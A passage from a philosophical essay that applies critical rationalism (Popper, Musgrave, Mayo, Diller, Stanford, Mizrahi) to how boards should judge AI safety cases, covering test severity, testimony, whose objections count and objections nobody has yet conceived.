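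This is a good answer when criticism has excluded something, but safety boards often have to decide when it hasn't. Suppose skilled attackers have spent a year trying and failing to get past one AI model's safeguards, and nobody has examined a second model. There is no specific objection to either. On Miller's account, criticism has excluded neither model, and the year of failed attacks does not count in favour of the first.

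Miller could reply that the policy of releasing an unexamined model is open to an obvious criticism, since unexamined systems often have serious faults. But this criticism counts more against the unexamined model than against the one that withstood a year of attacks only if a year of failed attacks makes serious faults less likely. Miller could call that claim another conjecture that has survived criticism. The board would then be relying on the claim because it had survived, which is what he says we have no reason to do.

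So Gadenne's charge seems too strong against Miller, who can at least tell refuted claims from unrefuted ones, but it is nearly true of the board's situation. Miller conceded that Popper's approach lacks an extensively developed account of decisions under uncertainty and risk.

### Mayo's objection

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, denied that survival is sufficient. Her target was Musgrave's wording, on which it is reasonable to believe whichever claim has *best* withstood serious criticism so far. The argument of Mayo (2006), in *Critical Rationalism and Its Failure to Withstand Critical Scrutiny*, goes roughly as follows:

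1. Passing a test makes it reasonable to believe a claim only if the claim would probably not have passed had it been false.
2. Musgrave's rule selects the claim that has withstood criticism best so far.
3. A claim can hold that position without anyone having tested it well. It may be the first claim anyone tested, or its rivals may have had even worse tests.
4. So a claim can satisfy the rule even though it would probably have done so if it were false.
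5. So satisfying the rule is not enough to make it reasonable to believe the claim.

To support the third premise, Mayo points to Popper's requirement for a severe test, that the theory predict a result its existing rivals don't. Meeting this requirement doesn't show that the result would be surprising if the theory were false, because a theory nobody has thought of might predict it too. Popper saw part of this difficulty. He warned that his formulas for corroboration measured nothing unless the evidence came from sincere efforts to overthrow the theory, and he added that no formula could capture sincerity. But a sincere effort can still be useless, as when de Havilland put a Comet fuselage through 16,000 cycles of pressure. Nothing suggests that the company was insincere.

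Mayo's alternative is to require severity. A claim *H* passes a severe test with a given result if:

1. the result agrees with *H*, and
2. if *H* were false, the test would very probably have produced a result that agreed with *H* less well.

The Comet test met only the agreement condition, because the overpressured section could easily have lasted 16,000 cycles even if the passenger aircraft were going to fail far sooner.

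Severity depends on the result and the claim as well as on the test. Mayo gives a numerical example, adapted here to a sagging girder. A surveyor measures the sag with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1 mm, and reports a problem only if the reading is at least 2 mm. Readings of 0.1 mm and 1.5 mm both pass. If the girder had sagged by 1 mm, about 80% of readings would be above 0.1 mm, but only about 30% would be above 1.5 mm. So a reading of 0.1 mm is fairly good evidence that the sag is less than 1 mm, while a reading of 1.5 mm is poor evidence for that claim. The 1.5 mm reading is still good evidence that the sag is less than 4 mm.

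Severity does not always need a probability model. Mayo cites the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, who suggests that a test is severe if it can lead us to a wrong conclusion only under extraordinary circumstances. With or without a probability model, we have to know something about how the test behaves when the claim is false. That knowledge has to come from experience with the test, which is why Mayo thinks Popper, who allowed himself only deductive logic, couldn't provide it.

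### Musgrave's reply

Musgrave protested that his rule had never favoured untested claims, since an untested claim can't have withstood tests better than any other. He also wrote that it is reasonable to believe the best survivor "if there is one", so when no claim has survived serious criticism, the rule doesn't support believing any. He thought a critical rationalist could adopt Mayo's own account of what makes criticism serious.

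That deals with claims nobody has tested. It is less convincing about claims people have tested badly, since a poor test can still be better than any its rivals have faced. If Musgrave does adopt Mayo's standard for serious criticism, a badly tested claim no longer qualifies, but then whether a claim qualifies depends mainly on how severely it was tested, and the word "best" adds little.

Musgrave also denied that he had to worry about theories nobody has thought of. Critical rationalists ask which of the *available* theories it is reasonable to believe, and, in his words, "you cannot believe an undreamt-of hypothesis."

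Mayo's first premise assumes that following a method of choosing beliefs is reasonable only if the method is reliable. Musgrave rejected this. He argued that we can reasonably follow an unreliable method until we find out that it is unreliable, just as we can reasonably believe something false until we find out that it is false. He admitted he had once written that critical rationalists deny the reliability of their method. He now said only that they need not prove the method reliable before following it, and that Mayo had not shown that it leads to more false beliefs than true ones.

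By Musgrave's own standard, though, a method should itself have withstood serious criticism. Suppose a company invents a new way of reviewing AI models and uses it for the first time next week, before anyone has checked whether it is reliable. If an untested claim doesn't qualify under the rule, an untested review method shouldn't qualify just because nobody has shown that it is unreliable.

### A board can decline

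Musgrave's remark about undreamt-of hypotheses makes sense for a physicist choosing between Newton's theory and Einstein's, because she needs some theory to work with and can't adopt one that doesn't exist yet. A release board is deciding whether to release a model, not which theory of the model to accept, and it can decline without a theory of how the safeguards would fail.

Nobody can believe a specific objection that has never occurred to anyone, but the board can still believe that such an objection exists, and worry about it. A novelist who has just finished a long manuscript can be confident that it contains a typing error without being able to say where. She would be foolish to promise her publisher a clean text just because she had corrected every error she knew about.

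Musgrave could reply as he did to sceptics who say we might be wrong about everything. He held that they criticise only our attempts to prove our beliefs, not the beliefs themselves. "There may be a flaw nobody has thought of" seems to be the same kind of objection, since it applies to every safety case.

But the suspicion is stronger if reviewers had two days than if they had two years, and stronger for a new kind of system than for one with a long record. The novelist has good reason to expect an error in a first draft and much less reason after three proofreaders have checked it. Unlike a sceptic's doubt, this suspicion varies with the evidence, so a board can weigh it without being able to name the flaw.

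Sometimes refusing one option means choosing a rival. If a hospital rejects a new lift and its patients must keep using an old one with a worn cable, the claim to test may be that the new lift is safer than the old one, and Musgrave's comparison becomes useful. The managers in charge of Challenger did not have to choose between rivals, because they could have waited for a warmer day. Most decisions about releasing an AI model are probably more like the launch, although delay can also do harm, especially if people would otherwise rely on an older model with worse safeguards.

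Mayo's requirement doesn't give the board an easy alternative. For her, "*H* is false" refers to a specific error, such as a girder having sagged by more than 1 mm, not to every way the world might differ from what we think. This lets her say how a test would behave if *H* were false. She acknowledges that, as a result, we can't count a large theory as severely tested while parts of it remain unprobed. Musgrave complained that this leaves her with nothing to say about which large theories to believe.

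The top claim of a safety case, like a large theory, is hard to test severely as a whole. A red team might severely test the claim that novices can't get answers to a particular set of harmful requests within a day. But a top claim that serious misuse will stay below a stated limit for six months also depends on there being no important kind of attack that the tests left out. If the board insists that every part of the top claim pass a severe test, it may never be able to accept a safety case. Mayo allows people to "accept" a large theory in a weaker sense, as a fruitful basis for further research, but accepting a safety case in that sense wouldn't settle whether to release a model.

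She does suggest a way to find what a set of tests has missed, by constructing a rival theory that fits all the results so far but differs elsewhere. Reviewers could do something similar by describing an unsafe system that would have passed every test in the safety case. For the Comet, this would have been an airliner whose cabin lasts only if it is overpressured first. For an AI model, it might be a model whose safeguards block harmful requests in English but not in Welsh. If nothing in the safety case shows that the real system differs from the one they describe, the reviewers have found a specific objection.

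### The Big Test

Popper called for the severest tests, and surviving a severer test ought to be better than surviving a milder one. Rowbottom (2008), in *The big test of corroboration*, pointed out an awkward consequence, which he called the problem of the Big Test. The severest test of any hypothesis is to perform every possible test of it, so demanding the severest tests means demanding all of them.

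The reasoning applies to any kind of test. Suppose we add a different test to an existing one and count the claim as surviving only if it passes both. A false claim then has two chances to fail, so the combined test is at least as severe as either test alone. We can repeat this until there are no more tests to add.

The release board could test the claim by releasing the model and watching what happens for six months. This would be the most thorough test, but the board would get the result only after it had already decided to release the model.

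Mayo's definition avoids this because it sets a threshold. A severe test is one that a false claim would *very probably* fail, and a test can meet that standard even if a more severe one exists. The definition doesn't specify how high the probability must be, so someone has to decide. It seems reasonable to require a higher probability when a mistake would kill people than when it would only inconvenience them.

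Rowbottom also proposed a "discontinuous" reading of Popper, on which a theory loses its corroboration when someone devises a new severe test that nobody has yet performed. This has some appeal for AI safety cases, because if a researcher publishes a new way of evading safeguards, the board should want to know whether it works on the model before relying on earlier tests. Taken strictly, though, the proposal would let anyone suspend a safety case indefinitely by devising severe tests faster than the developer could run them. The board therefore has to judge whether each new test is likely to expose a flaw that the earlier ones would have missed.

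## Whose objections count, at what time and by which standards

Two boards could disagree about whether a new test matters while both follow the survival rule. The relativised survival rule turns what the original leaves open into variables. A person or body *S* may accept a claim *p* at time *t*, by standards *V*, if:

1. *p* has faced criticism that is severe by *V* (the scrutiny condition), and
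2. every objection that *S* knows of at *t* has an adequate answer by *V* (the answer condition).

Cheyne (2006), in *Testimony, Induction and Reasonable Belief*, quotes a version of Musgrave's rule that specifies whose criticism counts and at what time. Under this version, a person *A* reasonably believes a hypothesis at time *t* if and only if it is the one that has best withstood serious criticism from *A* by then. The rule doesn't specify the standards for deciding what counts as serious criticism or whether a hypothesis has withstood it, and people can disagree about both.

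Musgrave's version also requires *A* to do the criticising. A release board does very little criticising itself. It mostly reads what engineers and red teams have written and has to decide how much of it to take on trust.

### Taking people's word for it

*A Critical-Rationalist Approach To Premise Acceptability* (Diller 2010) proposes that a statement is acceptable as a premise if the audience has no objection to it. Diller thinks we accept other people's assertions by default and need a reason only to reject one, for example that it conflicts with something we already know. In a face-to-face argument, it is up to the listener to object, and both sides may go on using any statement she doesn't reject. Someone writing a journal article has to work out what the intended readers would object to. A contributor to the Marxist journal *Capital & Class* can take the main tenets of Marxism for granted,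 but a contributor to *Analysis*, a journal of analytic philosophy, shouldn't take critical rationalism for granted.

Safety cases have to rely partly on claims the board doesn't check, because it can't check every sentence. If a developer states that its red team had six members and two weeks, the board will normally take that as given.

But an audience may have no objection only because it is ignorant. Diller mentions that in 2008 the celebrity chef Antony Worrall Thompson advised a magazine's readers to add henbane, which is poisonous, to salads. He had confused it with a weed called fat hen. Diller uses the story to show that what people tell us can affect what we do, but it is also a problem for his proposal. A reader who knew nothing about weeds would have had no objection to the chef's advice, and was the most likely to follow it.

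Diller's partial answer is that we should go back and check the information that matters most to us, and that specialised claims need people with the right expertise. A board could apply this by listing the premises that would make the system dangerous if they were false, and finding someone competent to check each one. His requirement that the listener speak up is harder to apply to a safety review, where the developer has to show that the system is safe. On the night before Challenger's launch, that burden shifted to the people objecting.

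Musgrave also thought we should trust what people tell us unless we have a specific reason not to. He held that believing something on another person's word is reasonable if and only if it has not failed to withstand your criticism. Cheyne objected that a claim can't fail to withstand criticism you never make, so anyone could make their beliefs reasonable by not criticising them. Musgrave agreed that avoiding criticism can't make a belief reasonable, and conceded that adults who could question what they hear don't have the excuse that children have for believing in Santa Claus.

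He also accepted Cheyne's more careful formulations, but there are two of these and he did not choose between them:

- The weaker one requires only that you have no sufficient reason to doubt the claim or the trustworthiness of the person making it.
- The stronger one, which Cheyne takes from Hume, also requires you to believe reasonably that the person is trustworthy.

The weaker formulation doesn't remove the original difficulty, because a board that asks no questions will often find no reason to doubt the developer. Musgrave's original concession handles this case better, since it counts against anyone who could have asked but didn't.

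The stronger formulation would require the board to check the red team's credentials. But the board will probably learn about those from someone else, whose trustworthiness it must then establish too, and so on. Cheyne concluded that critical rationalists face a dilemma, because a lax principle for testimony would let people reasonably believe almost anything they hear, while a strict one would put reasonable belief out of reach for most of us. He suspected that every theory of testimony might have this problem.

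This is less of a problem for boards than for philosophers, because boards don't have to establish anyone's trustworthiness from nothing. A board could pick five of the red team's reported attacks at random and watch an engineer repeat them. It would still be trusting the engineer and the computer, but it would have a good chance of noticing if the red team had made things up.

### The board, the company and the experts

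If *S* is the acceptor alone, the acceptor can at least meet the answer condition, since nobody can answer an objection they haven't heard. Under that condition, Jesse Moore was free to launch Challenger. This may be fair to Moore, but it hardly defends NASA, where managers two levels below him knew of the objection and had settled for a poor answer.

So perhaps *S* should be the whole organisation, but then it is unclear what the organisation knows. An employee in the accounts department of an AI company knows that a ban on a user takes two days to come into force. A member of the red team knows that a skilled attacker needs only an afternoon. Neither has an objection to the claim that bans will stop attackers before they do any harm, but they would have one if they combined what they know. The company has all the information needed for the objection, but nobody has stated it, so the objection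 is overlooked rather than undelivered.

American law has faced a similar problem. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court upheld a bank's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals. The trial judge had told the jury to treat the bank as knowing the sum of what its employees knew. This is a sensible way to judge a company afterwards, because it removes the advantage of dividing knowledge among departments. It is less useful to a board deciding whether to accept a safety case, because nobody has yet put together what the employees know.

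An expert community includes people outside the company, who may have seen the same flaw in someone else's system. Darrell Rowbottom, who raised the problem of the Big Test, has also argued that groups should make scientific judgements. He started from Popper's formulas for corroboration, which compare the probability of a test result if the hypothesis is true with the result's probability given background knowledge alone.

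Suppose 200 attacks on a model all fail. Two reviewers agree that this was almost certain to happen if the safeguards are sound. Before knowing whether they were sound, the first reviewer would have given this result a probability of only 0.3, so she considers it strong evidence for the safeguards. The second considers it weak evidence, because he has seen similar attacks fail against poor safeguards and would have given it a probability of 0.9.

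Rowbottom's *Intersubjective corroboration* (2008) considers whose probabilities to use. Popper wanted logical probabilities, which don't depend on anyone's opinion, but Rowbottom argues that Popper never showed how we could find out what they are. If everyone uses their own probabilities, what counts as impressive evidence might be a matter of convention or whim. Rowbottom prefers a group's probabilities, and he argues that group decisions are likely to be better than individual ones under several plausible conditions.

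The advantage comes from discussion, which corrects errors and makes more background knowledge available, as Rowbottom (2010) argues in *The indispensability of intersubjective probability*. *Group Level Interpretations of Probability* (Rowbottom 2012) treats a group's degree of belief as the odds at which its members agree to bet, rather than as a belief they all happen to share. A consensus among experts can then rest on their combined information, which an average of their separate estimates does not. If the accountant and the attacker each put the chance that bans will fail at 5%, the average is also 5%, but after a short conversation they might both say 60%.

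The odds a group agrees on can also hide what its members think. Thiokol made a single recommendation to launch, although its engineers had objected. A board that consults a group should therefore ask what the group decided, who disagreed and why.

*S* also cannot be literally everyone with relevant expertise. A doctoral student may have described the decisive attack in a thesis that few people have read, and most experts will never have access to a company's unreleased model. An ideal inquirer who knew every cogent objection would never accept a system with a hidden flaw, but no board could tell whether it had met that standard.

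It seems best to let *S* be the acceptor and to include the other people in *V*. By reasonable standards, criticism of a safety case is severe only if the search for objections reached the company's staff and relevant outside experts. The acceptor then has to answer only the objections it knows of, but it can't meet the scrutiny condition by staying ignorant of objections it should have found.

### Objections that arrive later

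A later objection can show that a belief was false without showing that it was unreasonable. Generations of people learned from their elders that the earth stands still, and Musgrave thought it would be crazy to call them unreasonable just because they were wrong. He suggested that there is an "age of epistemic responsibility", but adults in earlier centuries were sometimes no better able than children to check what they heard.

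His point applies to objections that a board could not have anticipated. If someone invents a new kind of attack in August, that doesn't show the board was unreasonable to accept the safety case in May.

But a late discovery can be about the review itself. The Nimrod inquiry reported three years after the fire, but it showed that QinetiQ's sign-off had been unreasonable, because QinetiQ had not read the reports when it signed off. Under the relativised survival rule, we should therefore judge an acceptor only by facts that already held at the rule's date, even if we discover them later.

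The acceptor often chooses the date of the decision, too. A red team might promise its report for Friday, and the board might vote on Thursday, when it knows of no unresolved objection. But the board knows the report is coming, so it has no good reason to vote before reading it unless waiting a day would do real harm.

In 1995, the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published a simple way to represent how acceptability changes as new arguments come in. His frameworks consist of a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which, and do not include what the arguments are about. An argument is acceptable with respect to a set of arguments if each of its attackers is attacked by at least one member of the set.

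There are several ways to decide which arguments to accept overall. The most cautious one yields what Dung called the grounded extension:

1. Accept every argument that has no attackers.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Accept any argument whose attackers you have now all rejected.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

Take three arguments about a model:

- *A*: The safeguards will hold, because a red team attacked the model for a month and never got past them.
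- *B*: The red team's report has last year's date on it, so the team must have attacked an older model.
- *C*: The date is a misprint, since the server logs show the attacks taking place last month on the model that is up for release.

*B* attacks *A*, and *C* attacks *B*.

| Day | Arguments the board knows | What happens | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | *A* | Nothing attacks *A* | *A* |
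| Tuesday | *A*, *B* | Nothing attacks *B*, and *B* defeats *A* | *B* |
| Wednesday | *A*, *B*, *C* | Nothing attacks *C*, and *C* defeats *B*, so *A* has no undefeated attacker | *A*, *C* |

In ordinary deductive logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when you add more. Here, adding *B* removes a conclusion and adding *C* restores it, as Simon's remark about Herbert restored the belief that all swans are white. The board was right to change its mind on both days. If people keep adding arguments, each attacking the one before, *A* is accepted whenever the total number of arguments is odd and rejected whenever it is even. The board therefore can't tell from *A*'s acceptance today whether *A* will still be accepted after the next argument.

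Dung's framework treats *A* the same on Monday, when nobody had tried to attack it, as on Wednesday, when an attack had failed. It takes the arguments as given and doesn't represent how hard anyone looked for others. It can help assess whether a safety case meets the answer condition, but it can't show whether the case meets the scrutiny condition.

It can also leave a choice open. Suppose the company has a second set of logs that contradicts the first, so that *B* and *C* attack each other. Every argument now has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty. Some of Dung's more permissive definitions let a reasoner accept either *A* and *C* together or *B* alone. A board that chose *A* and *C* because it wanted to release the model would be consistent, but its standards would be too low.

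### Do attacks on the argument count?

Critical rationalists disagree about what counts as a criticism. Bartley thought a person should abandon a position if the argument for it turns out to be invalid. In *Pancritical rationalism* (2015), Diller replies that only someone who believes in justification should do this. An invalid argument can have a true conclusion, so Diller thinks we should give up a claim only when we can derive something false from it.

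The best objection to the Comet's fatigue test was that the test section had been overpressured earlier. By Diller's standards, this would not have been a criticism of the claim that the Comet was safe, because nobody could derive anything false about the airliner from it. Undercutting defeaters, which attack the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false, would in general not count against a safety case's top claim. A company could therefore accept the claim even after losing all of its evidence.

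Diller is right about the logic, since discrediting a test doesn't show that the aircraft is dangerous. But the relativised survival rule is consistent with this and can still block acceptance. Once we disregard the fatigue test, the claim that the cabin will last for 10,000 flights no longer counts as having faced severe criticism, so it fails the scrutiny condition.

### Choosing lenient standards

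If the rule only requires criticism that is severe by *V*, it seems anyone could pass by choosing an undemanding *V*. The philosophers Miloš Taliga and Armando Cíntora have argued about a version of this problem.

Bartley's view that everything is open to criticism leads to a paradox, because the view must itself be open to criticism. If this means that someone could show it to be false, then anyone who did so would also show that it is open to criticism, as the view implies. In 2022, Taliga proposed a different definition to avoid the paradox. Something is criticisable if and only if we can derive consequences from it and check whether they conflict with "our preferred values", such as truth over falsity. A true statement can be criticisable in this sense, because the check may find no conflict.

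Cíntora (2024), in *Pancritical Rationalism Re Examined*, agreed that this removes the paradox, but he thought it created a serious problem. He imagined a creationist who reads Genesis as literal history and knows the scientific evidence against it. The creationist answers each piece of evidence with an ad hoc hypothesis, an extra assumption whose only purpose is to save his belief. If we object, he replies that he puts agreement with the Bible first and doesn't value simplicity or the avoidance of such assumptions. By his own values, his belief has survived severe criticism. Cíntora concluded that Taliga would have to call the creationist rational, along with anyone else whose values were odd but coherent, and that this leads to relativism. He also quoted the philosopher Imre Lakatos's complaint that there is little point in calling every position criticisable without specifying what form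 the criticism might take.

A developer could behave like the creationist by finding a reason to dismiss every attack that gets the red team past the safeguards. The developer might dismiss one attack because it took more than one attempt, another because it was in Welsh, and a third because the attacker had read a paper about it. By the developer's own standards, every objection would then have been answered.

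Taliga (2026) replies in *On comprehensively critical rationalism, relativism, and fake criticism* that this is not criticism. He points out that he had defined what can be criticised, not what is rational. Criticism aims to refute a view, so a person determined to save the view is only pretending to criticise it. Real criticism requires the right values, which for Taliga include objective truth, justice, clarity, charity towards an opponent's argument and a readiness to admit mistakes.

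Taliga concedes that he can't justify these values, but he thinks we can criticise a value in the light of others. We can ask whether promoting it makes the original problem worse, fails to achieve its aim, or endangers something else we care about. We always judge one value by others, but it doesn't follow that all values are equally good. Taliga rejects the charge that he is begging the question, because he takes that to be a fault in justifications and he isn't offering one. He adds that people can't criticise without following the rules of criticism, just as they can't play chess without following its rules.

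The phrase "fake criticism" doesn't by itself answer the charge of relativism. The creationist could agree that he isn't doing what Taliga calls criticism, just as someone playing draughts can agree that she isn't playing chess. Taliga goes further and calls the creationist's values misleading, dangerous and faulty, but a relativist will ask whose standards he is using to judge them.

Taliga's argument from consequences is better. People who explain away every adverse result are less likely to find out that they are wrong, and this is true of the creationist whatever his values are. The creationist can still say that he doesn't mind, and Taliga probably can't argue him out of that.

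A developer is in a weaker position than the creationist, because it can't say that it doesn't mind. It has claimed that serious misuse will stay below a stated limit, and it is asking other people to bear the risk if the claim is false. The board can check the developer's standards by applying them to a model now known to be unsafe. If outsiders got past the safeguards of last year's model within a week, and that model would have met the standards, the standards are too lenient. This amounts to applying Mayo's severity requirement to the standards themselves. The check can't reveal that the standards are lenient about a kind of failure nobody has met before, but it shows that choosing standards isn't purely a matter of taste.

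It is often hard to tell whether an excuse is ad hoc. A developer might sensibly disregard a successful attack because somebody had misconfigured a classifier that morning, but it should then disregard that morning's failed attacks too. If it waits until it has seen the results to decide which mornings count, the board should be suspicious even if each decision sounds reasonable.

Standards can also be too strict. A reviewer who works for a rival company could reject every answer as incomplete and keep an objection open for years. The board can ask what result would satisfy her, and set the objection aside if she can't describe one that anybody could obtain.

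### The incentive to avoid criticism

Diller regards taking critical arguments seriously as a moral commitment, and says it is an almost daily struggle not to dismiss inconvenient truths. Companies under commercial pressure may try less hard than he does. If they had to meet only the answer condition, it would often be in their interest not to hear such arguments.

When a developer has no unresolved objections, another reviewer can't improve its position under the answer condition and might worsen it by raising a new objection. When it does have one, another reviewer may help by supplying an answer, as *C* answered *B*. A developer that cared only about acceptance would therefore consult reviewers only until it had no unresolved objections. In the example with the logs, it would stop on Monday, or on Wednesday if it heard from *B*'s author.

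The scrutiny condition gives the developer a reason to consult more people, but only until the developer has received enough criticism to satisfy *V*. After that, the developer again has an incentive to stop. A board can reduce this incentive by choosing the reviewers itself and by deciding, before anyone sees a result, how long they will work.

#### A developer who consults nobody

Five engineers build a model, write its safety case and show it to no one. None of them knows of an objection, so they meet the answer condition. They may also have spent months looking for faults in their own work.

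The engineers' own checks count for something, because people find many of their own mistakes. But all five engineers share the assumptions behind the design, so they are less likely to find a mistake in those. Their checks might be enough for a program that sorts holiday photographs. For a model that could help someone build a weapon, any reasonable standard of severity would require outsiders to check the case too, and without that the engineers are not entitled to accept it, however sincerely they believe it.

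#### A firm that dismisses its red team

A red team raises six objections in spring. The firm answers four of them and dismisses the team in May. When the release board meets in July, nobody present raises an objection.

The two unanswered objections still count, because the firm knows about them and dismissing people doesn't answer objections. But the board will hear of them only if somebody kept a list and passes it on. If *S* is the board and it never receives the list, it meets the answer condition because the firm removed the people who would have reminded it. This is another reason to require, as part of *V*, that the board receive a record of every objection and what happened to it.

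We can't know whether the red team would also have raised a seventh objection in June, and the firm may have had an innocent reason for dismissing the team, such as poor work or a lack of money. But if engineers retrained the model in June, the red team never criticised the version that the board is considering. The board should ask for a new review of that version, whatever the reason for the dismissal.

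#### An insider who keeps quiet

An engineer discovers that the misuse detection system misses one alert in twenty when traffic is heavy. A colleague who reported a similar problem last year lost a promotion, so she tells nobody.

The board doesn't know of her objection, so it may meet the answer condition. If *S* is instead the company, and the company knows whatever any of its employees knows, then *S* doesn't meet the condition. The right choice of *S* depends on the purpose. The board's members may have acted reasonably, but if the company announces that nobody working there knows of an unresolved objection, the announcement is false.

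Whether the board acted reasonably depends partly on what it knew about the lost promotion. If it had heard about that, it had good reason to think engineers would hide problems, and it should not have treated their internal review as severe criticism. It could have offered them a way to report problems anonymously. If it had done so and the engineer still chose to say nothing, it would be hard to blame the board for her silence.

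#### Two boards with different reviewers

Two hospitals are considering the same AI system for reading chest X-rays. All of its training images came from a single make of scanner, which neither hospital uses. One hospital's reviewers include a radiologist, who notices this, and the hospital refuses the system. The other hospital's reviewers are all software engineers. They find no fault they can't resolve, and the board accepts the system.

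The relativised survival rule may permit this, if the engineers' review was severe by reasonable standards. That isn't contradictory, just as two people who read different timetables can reasonably expect the bus at different times. But a medical system probably hasn't faced severe criticism if no radiologist has examined it, so the second board should have looked for one.

If the second board learns that the first refused, it has a reason to doubt that its own reviewers were thorough enough, even before it finds out why the first refused. The developer has a motive not to mention the refusal, and could go from hospital to hospital until a board's reviewers raise no objection. Each board should therefore ask who else has considered the system, what they decided and why.

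Even after the boards share reviews and both know about the scanners, they might disagree about whether a trial on 200 of the hospital's own images is an adequate answer. If one hospital has a radiologist reread every X-ray and the other doesn't, they are accepting the system for different uses, and it may be reasonable for only the first to accept a trial on 200. If both plan to use it the same way, at least one should be able to explain what mistakes a larger trial would catch, or why those mistakes don't matter.

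## Reasons to expect objections nobody has stated

If the second hospital's board hears that the first refused the X-ray system, it learns that somebody probably has an objection, without yet knowing what it is. It isn't obvious that the board should give this any weight. When sceptics doubted scientific theories because of rivals that nobody had produced, the philosopher Philip Kitcher asked them to "give us a rival explanation" first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, most philosophers of science agree with him that the bare possibility of a rival isn't a reason to suspend belief.

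Evidence that an objection exists is a stronger reason for doubt than the mere possibility of one. Suppose a red team member who has been right before phones the release board on Friday. She says she has found a serious flaw in the safeguards, but a confidentiality agreement stops her from describing it until Monday. The board should wait, even though it doesn't know what the flaw is. It can't answer an objection it hasn't heard, so it can only look for the flaw, wait to hear more, or decide that she is probably mistaken.

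Usually nobody phones. Some philosophers think that history gives us a similar reason for doubt anyway.

### Stanford: theories nobody has thought of

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher of science P. Kyle Stanford argued that scientists have repeatedly picked the best theory they had while failing to think of others that their evidence supported just as well. The evidence for Aristotle's mechanics also supported the later theories of Descartes and Newton, which nobody had yet conceived. Mizrahi, in *The Problem of Unconceived Objections* (2014), sets out the argument in three steps:

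1. Past scientists typically failed to conceive of alternatives to their favourite successful theories.
2. So present scientists probably fail to conceive of alternatives to theirs.
3. So we should probably not believe our present theories.

In Stanford's sense, an "alternative" has to be a serious theory that the evidence supports. The hypothesis that God is blowing the galaxies apart is not an alternative to dark energy, because no evidence supports it. Muntean (2025) likewise distinguishes radically different theories that scientists cannot conceive of from alternatives that are merely logically possible.

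For the first step, Stanford relied mainly on nineteenth-century work on heredity. Darwin thought that parents' bodily features directly caused the same features in their offspring. He didn't consider that inherited material might be a common cause of both. The second step is an induction, and Stanford concedes that the historical record is fallible evidence.

The third step depends on how scientists reach their theories. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, explains that Stanford's target is eliminative inference, in which scientists rule out every candidate theory but one and accept that one. This works only if the true theory, or something close to it, was among the candidates. A safety case that rules out hazards one by one has the same weakness, since it depends on the further claim that there are no other hazards.

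### Mizrahi: objections nobody has thought of

Mizrahi applied the same reasoning to philosophy:

1. Past philosophers typically failed to conceive of serious objections to their favourite theories, which seemed defensible at the time.
2. So present philosophers probably fail to conceive of serious objections to theirs.
3. So we should probably not believe our present philosophical theories.

One of his examples is Popper's 1963 definition of when one theory is closer to the truth than another. In 1974 David Miller and Pavel Tichý each showed that, on this definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than any other. Another is the view that knowledge is justified true belief, which most philosophers supposedly took for granted until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963.

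Mizrahi gets from the second step to the third by assuming that theories with serious objections are unlikely to be true. This is doubtful, because a serious objection can be mistaken. Mizrahi's list includes Saul Kripke's objections to Bertrand Russell's theory of names, but some philosophers still defend descendants of Russell's theory. But this shouldn't much reassure someone accepting a safety case, because even a mistaken objection can be cogent until someone answers it.

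### Does answering objections support a claim?

Mizrahi also concludes that defending a claim against objections is no evidence for it. In 1986 the philosopher William Alston argued that perceiving God can support beliefs about God, mainly by answering seven objections. Ralph Baergen later raised one that Alston had missed: experiences of the kind Alston relied on lead some people to conclude that God does not exist, or does not care about them, as many Jews did after the Holocaust. Mizrahi thinks there is probably always another objection like this, so answering the first seven doesn't make Alston's claim any more likely to be true.

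He compares this to drawing balls from an urn that contains one red ball and 100 blue ones. If someone replaces every blue ball you draw, your chance of drawing the red one never improves. But answering an objection doesn't create a new one, so any eighth objection already existed before the others were answered.

Suppose a system has an independent 10% chance of having each of ten known faults, and a 50% chance of having some further fault that nobody has thought of. The chance that it has no faults is 0.9 to the power of 10, times 0.5, or about 17%. If engineers show that one of the known faults is absent, the chance rises to about 19%. If they rule out all ten, it rises to 50%, and work on the known faults can't raise it further. So answering objections supports the claim that the system has no faults, but the objections nobody has thought of limit how much. The answers would make no difference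 only if another fault were *certain*. Mizrahi's induction from the history of philosophy shows at most that another objection is probable, though he writes in places that there is always another.

He is right that answers can't replace positive evidence, and Feakins, Habli and Morgan make a similar complaint about AI safety cases. Answers can also add less confidence than they seem to. If the board had never allowed for a certain fault, hearing about it lowers the board's confidence, and a good answer may only restore that confidence. After hearing answers to forty objections, the board might then be about as confident as it was at the start.

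Mizrahi's conclusion creates a dilemma for theories such as Ralph Johnson's, which require a proper argument to include replies to objections as well as reasons. Requiring arguers to answer only the objections someone has conceived seems arbitrary, but if they must also answer unconceived ones, they can never finish. The relativised survival rule avoids this by requiring answers to known objections and a serious search for others. Mizrahi anticipates a reply of this sort and says that each side would still have a strong reason to suspend judgment about the other's position. That may be right about belief, but a board that suspends judgment has still not released the model, and it must be able to defend that decision too.

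### Is the history a fair sample?

Stanford's detailed cases cover three scientists over about 25 years. Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber objected that the failures of individuals don't show that science as a whole fails, because a larger community with more time may think of what each member missed. The community did fill the gaps Stanford describes, and fairly quickly.

Ruhmkorff adds that Stanford's sample is biased. Stanford looked at successive theories of the same thing, and scientists can now accept at most one of them. Nearly all of them were therefore bound to turn out to have had a better rival, however common or rare such rivals are for theories in general.

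The same history also supports opposite conclusions depending on how many plausible theories a field has. If there are only five and scientists have rejected four, the past failures are a reason to trust the fifth, but if there are thousands, the failures are a reason to expect more. Ruhmkorff argues that Stanford gives no evidence that there are many plausible theories rather than few. But he admits that this doesn't vindicate current theories, since nobody has shown that plausible rivals are few either.

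Nimrod, Challenger, the Comet and Tacoma Narrows are a biased sample too, because people rarely write case studies of systems that worked. A regulator could get a better sample by drawing 100 accepted safety cases at random and counting how many later faced a cogent objection. The count would probably be too low, since a flaw that never causes an accident can go unnoticed for decades, but the sample would include some successes.

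### Does the argument undermine itself?

Mizrahi does not endorse his own argument about philosophy. Anyone who accepts Stanford's argument must accept the parallel one, as Mizrahi argues in *An Absurd Consequence of Stanford’s New Induction over the History of Science*, and this leads to trouble:

1. Suppose Stanford's argument is a good reason not to believe our scientific theories.
2. Then the parallel argument is a good reason not to believe our philosophical theories.
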